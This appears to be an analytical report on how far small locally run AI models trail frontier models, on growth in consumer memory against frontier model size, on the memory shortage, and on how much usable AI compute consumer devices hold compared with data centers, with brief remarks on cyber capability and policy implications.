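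Local models may be capable enough for many everyday uses, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that they could handle most single-turn chat and reasoning queries.

Small models often achieve their scores by generating many tokens. Qwen3.8-27B generated 77.3 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index at low effort. The M4 Max laptop runs it at 20.5 tokens per second, so generating that many would take about 44 days without batching. Turning reasoning off saves time but reduces capability somewhat. Artificial Analysis found in April that Gemma 4 31B generated 5.5 times fewer tokens without reasoning and scored 32 instead of 39.

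### Has the lag been constant?

The ECI puts models of all sizes on one scale, so it can be used to check this. Epoch AI published scores in September 2026 for models released up to August. The next table lists each model since mid-2024 that set a new record among models with up to 40 billion parameters, along with the first model of any size to score at least as high. The last column shows the results of the same comparison using the low and high ends of the 90% interval for the small model's score.

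| Small model | Released | ECI | First model at that level | Lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months | 15 months |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months | 3–21 months |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months | 8–16 months |
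| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (hosted version) | February 2026 | 144.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months | 10–14 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months | 8–16 months |

The lag has clearly not been constant on this measure, but much of the variation is noise. Phi-4 scored one point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. If it had scored slightly lower than Claude, its lag would have been six months instead of three. The two single-value ranges are also too narrow, because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the frontier models' scores.

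Since mid-2025, the lag seems to have grown from about 8 months to 12, but the ranges overlap. Epoch AI's data also leave out some of the strongest small models, such as EXAONE 4.0 32B and Qwen3.8-27B. Adding them would probably shorten the estimated lag.

On the Intelligence Index, by contrast, the lag appears slightly shorter than in 2025. In yaroslavvb's calculation, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 by mid-August, so it was a little over five months behind GPT-5.4's level. Epoch AI found a lag of 6.3 months on this index in 2025.

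The ECI scores of Qwen3.8-27B's near-equals make the two measures easier to reconcile. GLM-5.2 scores 152 and GPT-5.6 Luna scores 156. If Qwen3.8-27B scored between them, it would match the frontier of November 2025 to February 2026, a lag of six to nine months. It might well score lower, because a small model can do better on one set of tests than on another.

A lag of roughly 5 to 12 months behind the frontier fits the top class of consumer hardware in both 2025 and 2026, and the choice of test affects the estimate more than the year does. Straight-line trends are a poor way to predict how this lag will change. In Epoch AI's original data, small models gained 125 points a year on LM Arena and frontier models gained 80. At those rates, small models would overtake the frontier by mid-2027, which is impossible because the frontier is by definition the best model of any size.

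### Facts

The clearest weakness of small models is factual recall. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, adds points for correct answers, deducts points for wrong ones and lets a model decline to answer. A negative score means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

| Model | Parameters | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | −45 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | −42 |
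| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 397 billion | −30 |
| GPT-5, medium or low effort | not public | −10 |

Artificial Analysis chose these models partly because Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B had the same overall scores as GPT-5 at medium and low effort, though they remained far behind it on facts. The Qwen3.5 models are especially useful to compare because they share a developer and a generation, and the larger one scored 12 points higher. It still trailed GPT-5, which suggests that training matters as well as size.

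Facts compress badly because a model often can't work them out from anything else it knows. It can store one method of solving equations and use it on an unlimited number of problems, but it has to store the birthplace of a minor politician separately. Each such fact takes up capacity, and a 16 GB file can hold only so many. More reasoning can't retrieve a fact that the weights never held, and Artificial Analysis concludes that these models cannot close the gap through reasoning effort alone.

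A small model can make up for some of this by searching the web or documents on the device. This works best when the model can generate relevant queries and detect when it lacks the information to answer. AA-Omniscience measures the second ability, among other things, and these two models do badly on it.

### Software work and long tasks

The April results suggest that these models can work well as agents, even though agents have to plan, call tools and recover from mistakes. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of TerminalBench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, while GPT-5 at low effort solved 27%.

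Alibaba has since reported that Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.4 for Qwen3.6-27B, and 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software projects. In these results, listed by Qubrid, a company that sells access to AI models, Qwen3.8-27B led the models it was compared with on agentic coding and computer use. It trailed frontier models on GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The results are Alibaba's own, but the pattern agrees with the independent April results.

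Software work may suit small models because they can find much of the information they need in the project's files and error messages. Developers can also generate large amounts of training material and check it automatically by running the programs' tests.

None of these results shows how quickly small models become unreliable as tasks get longer. If an agent must complete 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, a 99.5% success rate per step gives it a 61% chance of finishing, while a 99% rate gives it a 37% chance. A difference too small to notice in a short test would then matter a great deal in a long task. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which should weaken the effect, but only if the model is good at noticing its mistakes.

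The low score on the newer Intelligence Index, which contains more realistic work, is consistent with this worry. But the score doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks may also be harder in other ways. Quantization may add to the problem by making an agent call nonexistent tools more often.

The hardware also makes long tasks harder. An agent working on a large program may need to read 100,000 tokens of code. An M4 Max running Qwen3.8-27B at its measured speed of 225 tokens per second would take more than seven minutes to read them before the agent wrote anything. The agent can keep the result in its KV cache for later steps if the cache fits in memory.

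### Cyber capabilities

Open-weight models lag further behind in cyber tasks than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best of them, GLM-5.3, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Another entry describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

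GLM-5.3 is a leading open-weight model that wasn't built for a gaming PC, and neither result shows that a small model could do the same. Overall scores allow only a rough guess about when one might. Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 about two months after GLM-5.2 was released, while the ECI figures put small models about eight months behind the best open-weight ones. If cyber skill followed the same pattern, a model for a gaming GPU would match GLM-5.3 between about the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027.

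It could well take longer. Finding an attack depends partly on detailed knowledge of particular software, which small models tend to lack. A task that costs $1,000 on rented hardware also requires a lot of inference, which would take one PC a long time.

### What a steady lag implies

If small models always trail the frontier by 12 months, any capability that frontier models have today, including a dangerous one, will be available on a gaming PC in a year. Restricting access to the frontier model would delay this but not prevent it, unless developers also stopped publishing small models that had caught up.

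Models that fit on a gaming PC can fall further behind the frontier in capability even if the lag in months stays the same, because the capability gap is the lag multiplied by the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that this rate rose from 6 ECI points a year for models without reasoning to 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A 12-month lag would put small models 6 points behind at the earlier rate and 14 points behind at the current one.

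Which of these matters more depends on the danger. If an attacker needs only a certain level of skill, as Byrnes argues about starting a pandemic, the delay matters more, and defenders have 5 to 12 months to prepare once a frontier model reaches that level. If an attacker's AI must outperform other AI systems, such as those defending a bank's network, being a year behind is a serious disadvantage. That disadvantage disappears against a target whose owner hasn't updated its defences.

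## Is consumer memory keeping pace with the size of frontier models?

Consumer memory is not keeping pace. Between July 2022 and July 2026, the size of the largest open-weight model grew from 176 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, while memory on the best gaming card grew from 24 GB to 32 GB. A worldwide memory shortage is now making extra memory more expensive. People with ordinary hardware can run better AI than before mainly because small models have improved, much more in reasoning and programming than in factual knowledge.

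### The growth of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' sizes, so anyone can work out how much memory the weights need. The table lists this figure for some of the largest leading models since 2022, at the precision in which the developer released each one.

| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Bits per weight | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
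| July 2022 | BLOOM | 176 billion | 176 billion | 16 | 352 GB |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 | 671 GB |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 | about 1,000 GB |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 8 | 675 GB |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4 and 8 | 865 GB |
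| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4 | at least 1,400 GB |
| November 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 4 or 8 | 525 or 1,050 GB |

The Kimi K3 figures come from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and SemiAnalysis confirms the 4-bit format. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives that model's parameter counts, and the table shows the memory those parameters would need at two common precisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro mixes two precisions, so its memory figure is the size of its files, listed in *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*.

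BLOOM and Kimi K3 came out four years apart. The number of parameters rose by a factor of 2,800 ÷ 176 = 15.9, an average of 2.0 times a year (the fourth root of 15.9). The memory needed to hold them rose by a factor of 1,400 ÷ 352 = 4.0, an average of 41% a year (the fourth root of 4.0 is 1.41).

These rates depend heavily on which models are compared. Kimi K3 is unusually large, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports the developer's claim that no earlier open model came close to its size class. If the calculation ended with Mistral Large 4 instead, the parameter count would have grown by 51% a year.

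Memory needs grew more slowly than parameter counts because developers went from 16 bits per weight to 4. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), number formats have little or no room to shrink further, which is consistent with the severe accuracy losses small models suffer at 2 bits. If that is right, memory needs will soon grow about as fast as parameter counts.

The amount of data the chip reads for each token has fallen, though. BLOOM needed all 352 GB of its weights for every token, while Kimi K3 needs about 52 GB. Apple's M5 Max laptop chip reads 614 GB per second, so it could generate almost 12 tokens per second with Kimi K3. That would be fast enough to use if the laptop had enough memory to hold the model.

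### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the sizes of their frontier models secret, so the figures in circulation are estimates. One way to estimate a model's size is to test how many questions about obscure facts it can answer, since a model needs weights to store each fact. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions, such as when a little-known museum opened, and tested 93 open-weight models of known size on them. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

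| Closed model | Estimated parameters | 90% range | Memory at 4 bits, central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion | 1,000 GB |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | 1,750 GB |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion | 2,350 GB |

These numbers estimate how large an open-weight model would have to be to match each model's knowledge. Above 1 trillion parameters, they are based on only two open-weight models. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for the newer Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Still, GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to fit on a consumer device, because even the low end of its range would take up 750 GB at 4 bits.

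### The growth of consumer memory

| Machine | 2022 | Latest | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming GPU | 24 GB (RTX 3090 Ti) | 32 GB (RTX 5090, still the top card in 2026) | fourth root of 32 ÷ 24 = 1.07, or 7% |
| Top MacBook Pro | 64 GB (M1 Max) | 128 GB (M5 Max, 2026) | fourth root of 128 ÷ 64 = 1.19, or 19% |
| Standard iPhone | 6 GB (iPhone 14) | 8 GB (iPhone 17, 2025) | cube root of 8 ÷ 6 = 1.10, or 10% |
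| Most common gaming PC | 16 GB, plus 8 GB on the graphics card | the same in 2025 | none |

The standard iPhone stands in for a typical phone, although many cheaper Android phones have less memory. The last row uses a monthly survey of users' computers by Valve, which runs the Steam game store. It shows the most common amounts of memory, which can stay the same for years while the average rises. Gamers probably also own better machines than most people.

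The MacBook's maximum memory grew only early in the period. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the top model has had 128 GB since the M3 Max of November 2023, and the next two generations increased memory bandwidth but not capacity.

In July 2022, BLOOM's weights would have filled 15 of the best gaming cards or 6 of the best MacBooks. Four years later, Kimi K3's weights would fill 44 cards or 11 MacBooks. The gap would have grown even more without the move to fewer bits per weight, since a 4-bit copy of BLOOM would have fitted on 4 cards.

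### The memory shortage

Consumer memory is unlikely to catch up soon because data centers are buying so much of the memory that factories can produce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most HBM and most of the ordinary memory (DRAM) in phones and PCs. HBM is more profitable, so the three companies have moved production towards it. It also takes up more of their capacity, using about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to Micron.

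The HBM market nearly doubled from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to industry figures used by Epoch AI. By April 2026, the three companies were meeting only about 60% of demand for memory, according to InfoCom's *Συνεχίζεται η έλλειψη μνήμης DRAM λόγω της ζήτησης AI* (2026), a Greek news report based on Nikkei Asia's figures.

Device makers have mostly responded by raising prices. Eastern Eye's *Smartphones and PCs may get up to 20 per cent more expensive* describes the early stages, when the prices of some memory products had doubled or tripled within months. Asus announced increases from 5 January, Dell reportedly planned to charge $55 to $765 more for its larger memory options, and Lenovo stockpiled chips. Liu (2026) reports in *Memory shortage drives long-term uptrend as Apple hikes prices* that Apple had raised its prices by the end of June.

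The memory shortage affects cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their cost. Shrivastava's *Samsung warns RAM supply-demand gap will widen even further in 2027* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that by mid-2026 memory and storage chips could make up over a third of the cost of an entry-level phone and about a fifth of the cost of a premium one.

Forecasts for phone shipments have dropped sharply. Around the start of 2026, Counterpoint expected shipments to fall by 2.1% that year. In December, the market research firm IDC put the fall at 14%, and it expects another drop of 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million phones, the lowest number since 2012. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC also expects the average price to rise by 16.5% in 2027, to $682. If people keep their phones longer, memory in the phones they use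 will grow even more slowly than memory in new models.

Suppliers expect the shortage to last for at least another year. Liu takes Micron's outlook to mean that relief is unlikely before 2028, and Amir (2026) reports a similar view from Samsung in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*. The chairman of SK Group, which owns SK Hynix, has said that shortages of AI memory could last until 2030. These companies profit from high prices and may benefit when worried customers order early, so their forecasts deserve some caution. But construction schedules also point to 2028. InfoCom reports that Samsung's next plant will reach full production only after 2027 and that Micron's new plant in Hiroshima will open in 2028.

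### Capability per parameter

The memory needed for a given level of capability has been falling quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best models that fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro, all scored on the same version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In May 2024, the best was Llama 3 70B, which needed about 40 GB and scored 10. Two years later, Qwen3.6-27B needed 15 GB and scored 46.

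The article describes the overall rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. That isn't meaningful, because a score of 40 on the index doesn't represent twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision versions of the models, while the laptop runs compressed copies.

Comparing the memory needed for similar scores is more informative. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b needed 63 GB for a score of 33. By April 2026, Gemma 4 31B needed 17 GB for a score of 39. The memory requirement therefore halved about every four months, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. Gemma is also slower, because it uses all its weights for every token, while gpt-oss-120b uses only about 3 GB of them.

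Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, studied the trend more systematically. They defined a model's capability density as:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density, which is its effective size divided by its actual size, is 3.

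To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve relating a model's size to how well it predicts the correct answers, and another relating this prediction quality to the benchmark score. For the second curve they also used larger, well-trained models, because the smallest models did little better than guessing. They could then read both curves backwards to convert any model's score into an effective size.

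The researchers applied the method to 29 open-weight base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants), using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama model in February 2023 to about 3 in 2024, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 in a year.

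The exact rate is not very reliable. The trend line follows only the densest model at each date, and a developer can make a small model rank as the densest by tuning it to the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some base models were probably trained on material resembling the benchmarks, and that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Several of the researchers work for ModelBest, which makes the MiniCPM models. Those models served as the reference and also ranked among the densest.

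The study also leaves out reasoning models. The density calculation counts only parameters, so it can't measure how much a small model gains by generating more tokens.

A later test using Li's factual questions produced a very different result. Li estimated how much scores improved over time among models of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, scores should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

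On other benchmarks, Li did find large gains at a fixed size:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | General academic questions | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 points |

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA result covers only ten models, but it is consistent with the result of Li's own test.

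Li's method has weaknesses too. Li dropped questions that a larger model in the selection group got wrong and a smaller one got right, which partly creates the link between size and score. If newer models decline to answer more often, those refusals could also hide some growth in knowledge. But these problems would have to be large to explain a tenfold difference from the densing law. Even at the top of Li's 95% confidence interval, the size needed for a given level of factual recall halves only about every 14 months.

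### Running the current frontier model at home

Running a frontier model at home is impossible for almost everyone, and it is getting harder. If frontier models' memory needs keep growing by 41% a year and gaming cards' memory by 7%, the number of cards needed to hold a frontier model will double about every two and a half years. If the number of parameters keeps doubling every year and weights stay at 4 bits, the number of cards will nearly double every year. No one can run GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 at home, however much memory they have, because the developers don't release the weights.

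A laptop could store Kimi K3 on its solid-state drive and load the active weights from there for each token. At 7 GB per second, loading them would take about 7 seconds per token, or about two hours for a 1,000-token answer.

A few expensive desktops can hold other leading open-weight models. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB of memory for about $9,500, enough to hold a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 (377 GB). But GLM-5.2 scored only one point higher than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index, so the extra memory brought very little improvement in the skills that index measures.

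### Running last year's capability at home

The models that people can run on a top gaming card are mostly keeping pace with the frontier in capability, with the best about 5 to 12 months behind on general benchmarks. Growth in consumer memory contributed little to this, since Qwen3.8-27B also fits on a 24 GB card from 2022. The most common gaming PC, with 8 GB on its graphics card, can fit K2 Horizon 7B, which may be up to 15 months behind. Owners of existing machines could therefore still get better models despite the memory shortage, provided that developers keep publishing small ones.

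Consumer memory is not keeping pace with the model size needed for frontier-level factual knowledge. Li estimates that an open-weight model would need at least 650 billion parameters to match the factual knowledge of OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. Even if the required size halved every 14 months, it would take more than five years to fall to 27 billion.

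## How much usable computing power do consumer devices hold?

On paper, the world's gaming GPUs, recent laptops and better phones hold roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold to data centers. Each total is around 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022. Only about 15% of the consumer total would be free to run a model at any given moment, even if every owner agreed to take part. In the largest volunteer computing projects, well under 1% of owners took part.

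### The data-center side

The usual figure for the world's AI computing power is more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly infers the numbers. For Nvidia, it divides the company's AI hardware revenue by estimated prices. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia claimed. To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

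The database covers the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and more recently Cambricon. It leaves out gaming GPUs, so none of the consumer hardware below appears in it. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters little because most of the chips are new. A bigger problem is that it counts chips once the seller delivers them, even if nobody has plugged them in yet.

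Epoch AI estimated in January that capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The estimate comes from a trend line through quarterly sales, including the surge of 2023. Growth looks slower without that surge. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 finding that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

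The total is also well past 15 million by now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The stock had tripled in a year, so buyers must have added about 13 million in 2025. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a cruder method, scaling up Nvidia's Blackwell sales by assumed market shares, and gets a similar figure for yearly world output of about 5 million Blackwell-equivalents, or roughly 12.5 million H100-equivalents.

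Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. Applying that rate to the 20 million H100-equivalents gives about 52 million sold by the end of 2026. If installation takes as long as it did in 2025, 30 to 40 million of them are running.

Even this understates how much the data centers have gained for inference. According to the same finding, their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the year. Epoch AI's index of that capacity includes memory and the links between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

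### How far behind an H100 is a consumer device?

In 2025, a researcher who helped draft the treaty proposal accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* guessed that an H100 is perhaps 3 to 300 times better at AI tasks than most consumer laptops, and probably less than 10 times better than a top gaming GPU. The researcher knew of no good published work making this comparison for a wide variety of consumer hardware.

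Specifications and some later measurements fit the guess quite well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s, a ratio of three to one. Compared with the newer RTX 5090, the H100 has about 2.4 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed (with the 5090 at its fastest setting), 1.9 times the memory bandwidth and 2.5 times the memory capacity. GigaGPU's *RTX 5090 vs H100 for AI Inference* reports that Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, runs at 1,920 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and about 3,500 on the H100. GigaGPU rents out such cards, so it isn't a neutral source, but the speed ratio of 1.8 is close to the bandwidth ratio.

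With a single user, the two can be even closer. SpecPicks' *Hardware Benchmarks*, which collects results from hobbyists, ranks the RTX 5090 second to a version of the H100 on models of this size, though the H100's ranking is based on one measurement.

Laptops vary much more. The M4 Max has a sixth of an H100's memory bandwidth but only about a seventieth of its arithmetic speed. Measurements by Qiu and colleagues imply that the M4 Max performs about 14 trillion operations per second, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft treaty, attributes 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second to each H100. The M4 chip in a MacBook Air has a quarter as many graphics cores as the M4 Max, so its arithmetic is roughly 280 times slower than an H100's, while its bandwidth is 28 times lower. The range of 3 to 300 is so wide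 partly because it covers both memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

### Counting the devices

**Gaming GPUs.** The market research firm Jon Peddie Research put 2025 sales of desktop graphics cards at 44.28 million, nearly 10 million more than in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share*. The number in use is less certain. In late 2024, TechPowerUp reported the firm's forecast that 119 million would be in use a few years later. That forecast rose to 172 million in GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4'25 AIB report* and to 183 million a quarter later in Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%*. Part of the rise is because the newer forecasts run to a later date, but most of it is clearly because the firm revised its estimates. A middle estimate of the number in use today is 150 million.

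Gaming laptops also contain separate GPUs. Peddie, in *Q1'26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, forecasts that 3 billion PC graphics processors of all kinds will be in use by the end of 2029, and that 12% of PCs will have a separate one. Multiplying the two gives 360 million separate GPUs, about 180 million beyond the desktop cards. But 3 billion is more than ten years of sales at the 70 million shipped in the first quarter of 2026, and many PCs don't last that long. A more cautious guess of 100 million gaming laptops brings the total to 250 million gaming GPUs, with a range of 150 to 350 million.

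**Laptops.** Peddie's firm counted 57.6 million PC processors in the first quarter of 2026, 15.7 million of them for desktops. At that rate, the other 41.9 million amount to about 170 million laptops a year, or 500 million over three years. If half of those have at least 16 GB of memory and no gaming GPU, 250 million laptops are suitable. The one-half share is an assumption, and anything from 150 to 400 million seems possible.

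IDC's figures for shipments and yearly declines imply that manufacturers shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025 and 1.09 billion in 2026. That makes roughly 3.5 billion over three years. If 30% of those have at least 8 GB of memory and a fast chip, that is about 1 billion phones, though the number could be half or twice that.

The per-device figures below come from manufacturers' specifications for ordinary devices. The gaming card is an RTX 4060 with 8 GB of memory, the most common amount in Valve's survey. For laptops and phones, the arithmetic figure is the peak speed of the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for AI.

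| Device | Number | 8-bit operations per second | Bandwidth | Total arithmetic, in H100s | Total bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | 250 million | 121 trillion | 272 GB/s | 15 million | 20 million |
| Recent laptop | 250 million | 40 trillion | 120 GB/s | 5 million | 9 million |
| Better phone | 1 billion | 35 trillion | 70 GB/s | 18 million | 21 million |
| All | 1.5 billion | | | 38 million | 50 million |

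The last column is based on an H100 bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second. Newer data-center chips have a similar ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic (a B200 reads 8,000 GB per second and counts as 2.5 H100s), so both columns can be compared with the 52 million H100-equivalents in data centers.

Using the lowest and highest device counts throughout gives a range of 21 to 65 million for the arithmetic total and 28 to 85 million for the bandwidth total. The per-device figures could also be off by a factor of two. The phone figure is the least reliable, because language model software often can't come close to an NPU's peak speed.

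An older calculation gives some support to the estimate for gaming GPUs. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplied annual spending on GPUs by performance per dollar and removed the GPUs likely to have failed, to get 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹, mostly at 32-bit precision. An RTX 4060 does 15 trillion such operations per second, so 250 million of them would do 3.8 × 10²¹. The agreement is partly luck, because the 2023 calculation included data-center GPUs and probably some GPUs built into other chips.

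Data centers' share of computing power is growing fast. In Epoch AI's data, all the AI chips sold in 2022 total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of the computing power of the gaming GPUs in use at the time. Data centers have since roughly caught up, and their computing power is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Jon Peddie Research expects desktop graphics card sales to shrink by 3.3% a year between 2024 and 2029. If these trends continue, consumer devices will hold a small fraction of the total within a few years.

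### How much of it is free at any moment

Most of these devices are off, asleep, busy or running on battery most of the time. No survey covers all of this, so the shares in the next table are assumptions.

| Device | Enough memory | Powered, awake and idle | Usable connection | Speed kept when hot | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | 70% | 25% | 90% | 100% | 16% |
| Recent laptop | already in the count | 15% | 90% | 80% | 11% |
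| Better phone | already in the count | 30% | 90% | 60% | 16% |

The 25% is based on a gaming PC that is idle but awake for six hours a day, and the 30% on a phone that spends seven hours on its charger overnight. The phone's 60% is the drop that Tummalapalli and colleagues measured on an iPhone. If each device runs its own model, its connection only has to be good enough to receive a task and return some text. Splitting one model across devices would rule out many more devices.

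Applied to the totals above, these shares leave the equivalent of about 7.5 million H100s in bandwidth and 6 million in arithmetic, roughly 15% of each total. Idle time affects these figures most, and owners can change it. Computers in the volunteer project SETI@home were on about 80% of the time in the mid-2000s, but they belonged to enthusiasts. If everyone left their gaming PC on all night, the usable share of gaming PCs' computing power would roughly double.

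Even 7.5 million H100-equivalents is more than four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But using the idle consumer hardware requires the cooperation of hundreds of millions of owners. By contrast, a few executives can direct most of the world's AI computing, because five companies own 71% of it, as Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases.

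### What volunteers have actually contributed

Volunteer computing offers the best evidence on how many owners would cooperate. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley launched in 1999, used people's idle computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Over 5 million people signed up during the project's life, but it had only about 280,000 active computers in late 2009, less than 0.03% of the world's more than one billion PCs at the time.

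The number of active computers halved in under four years, to about 145,000 by mid-2013, and was about the same when the project stopped handing out work in March 2020. But total computing speed was somewhat under a quadrillion operations per second in both 2009 and 2020, because the remaining volunteers' machines had become faster.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, grew much larger. It had around 30,000 active devices at the start of 2020, and more than a million joined in the months after it turned to the coronavirus that spring. Its researchers conservatively estimated a peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was faster than any single supercomputer of the time.

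That record equals about 15,000 H100s at 32-bit precision, less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 280,000 GPUs were probably about 0.2% of the graphics cards in use. The project set the record during a pandemic, when many people were stuck at home and almost everyone supported its cause. It lost most of the extra capacity within about a year.

If 0.2% of owners took part today, the 7.5 million H100s' worth of free bandwidth would shrink to 15,000. The true figure might be a few times higher, because volunteers leave their machines on longer and tend to own better ones.

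Payment can recruit more people. The cryptocurrency Ethereum paid GPU owners for calculations until September 2022, and at its peak that year the network did about 10¹⁵ of them per second. An RTX 3070 gaming card did about 60 million per second, which suggests that about 17 million GPUs were at work. That is sixty times as many as Folding@home's record, though many of the cards were in warehouses rather than homes.

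A company that controls an operating system or a popular app could reach even more devices by including a model in an update. Its reach would then depend less on owners' consent, as is also true of criminals who hijack devices.

### How many copies of a small model?

Converting device counts into numbers of model copies assumes that each device runs one complete model and handles one conversation at a time. Availability is the same as before, except that heat slows a copy but does not stop it. Each row assumes that all participating devices are of one kind. Gaming PCs and laptops run K2 Horizon 7B (about 4.5 GB) at two-thirds of the bandwidth ceiling. Phones run LFM3-1.7B at a speed similar to those measured on warm phones.

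| Device | Available at once | Speed of each copy | Copies from 1 million devices | Copies from 100 million devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC, 8 GB card | 16% | 40 tokens/s | 160,000 | 16 million |
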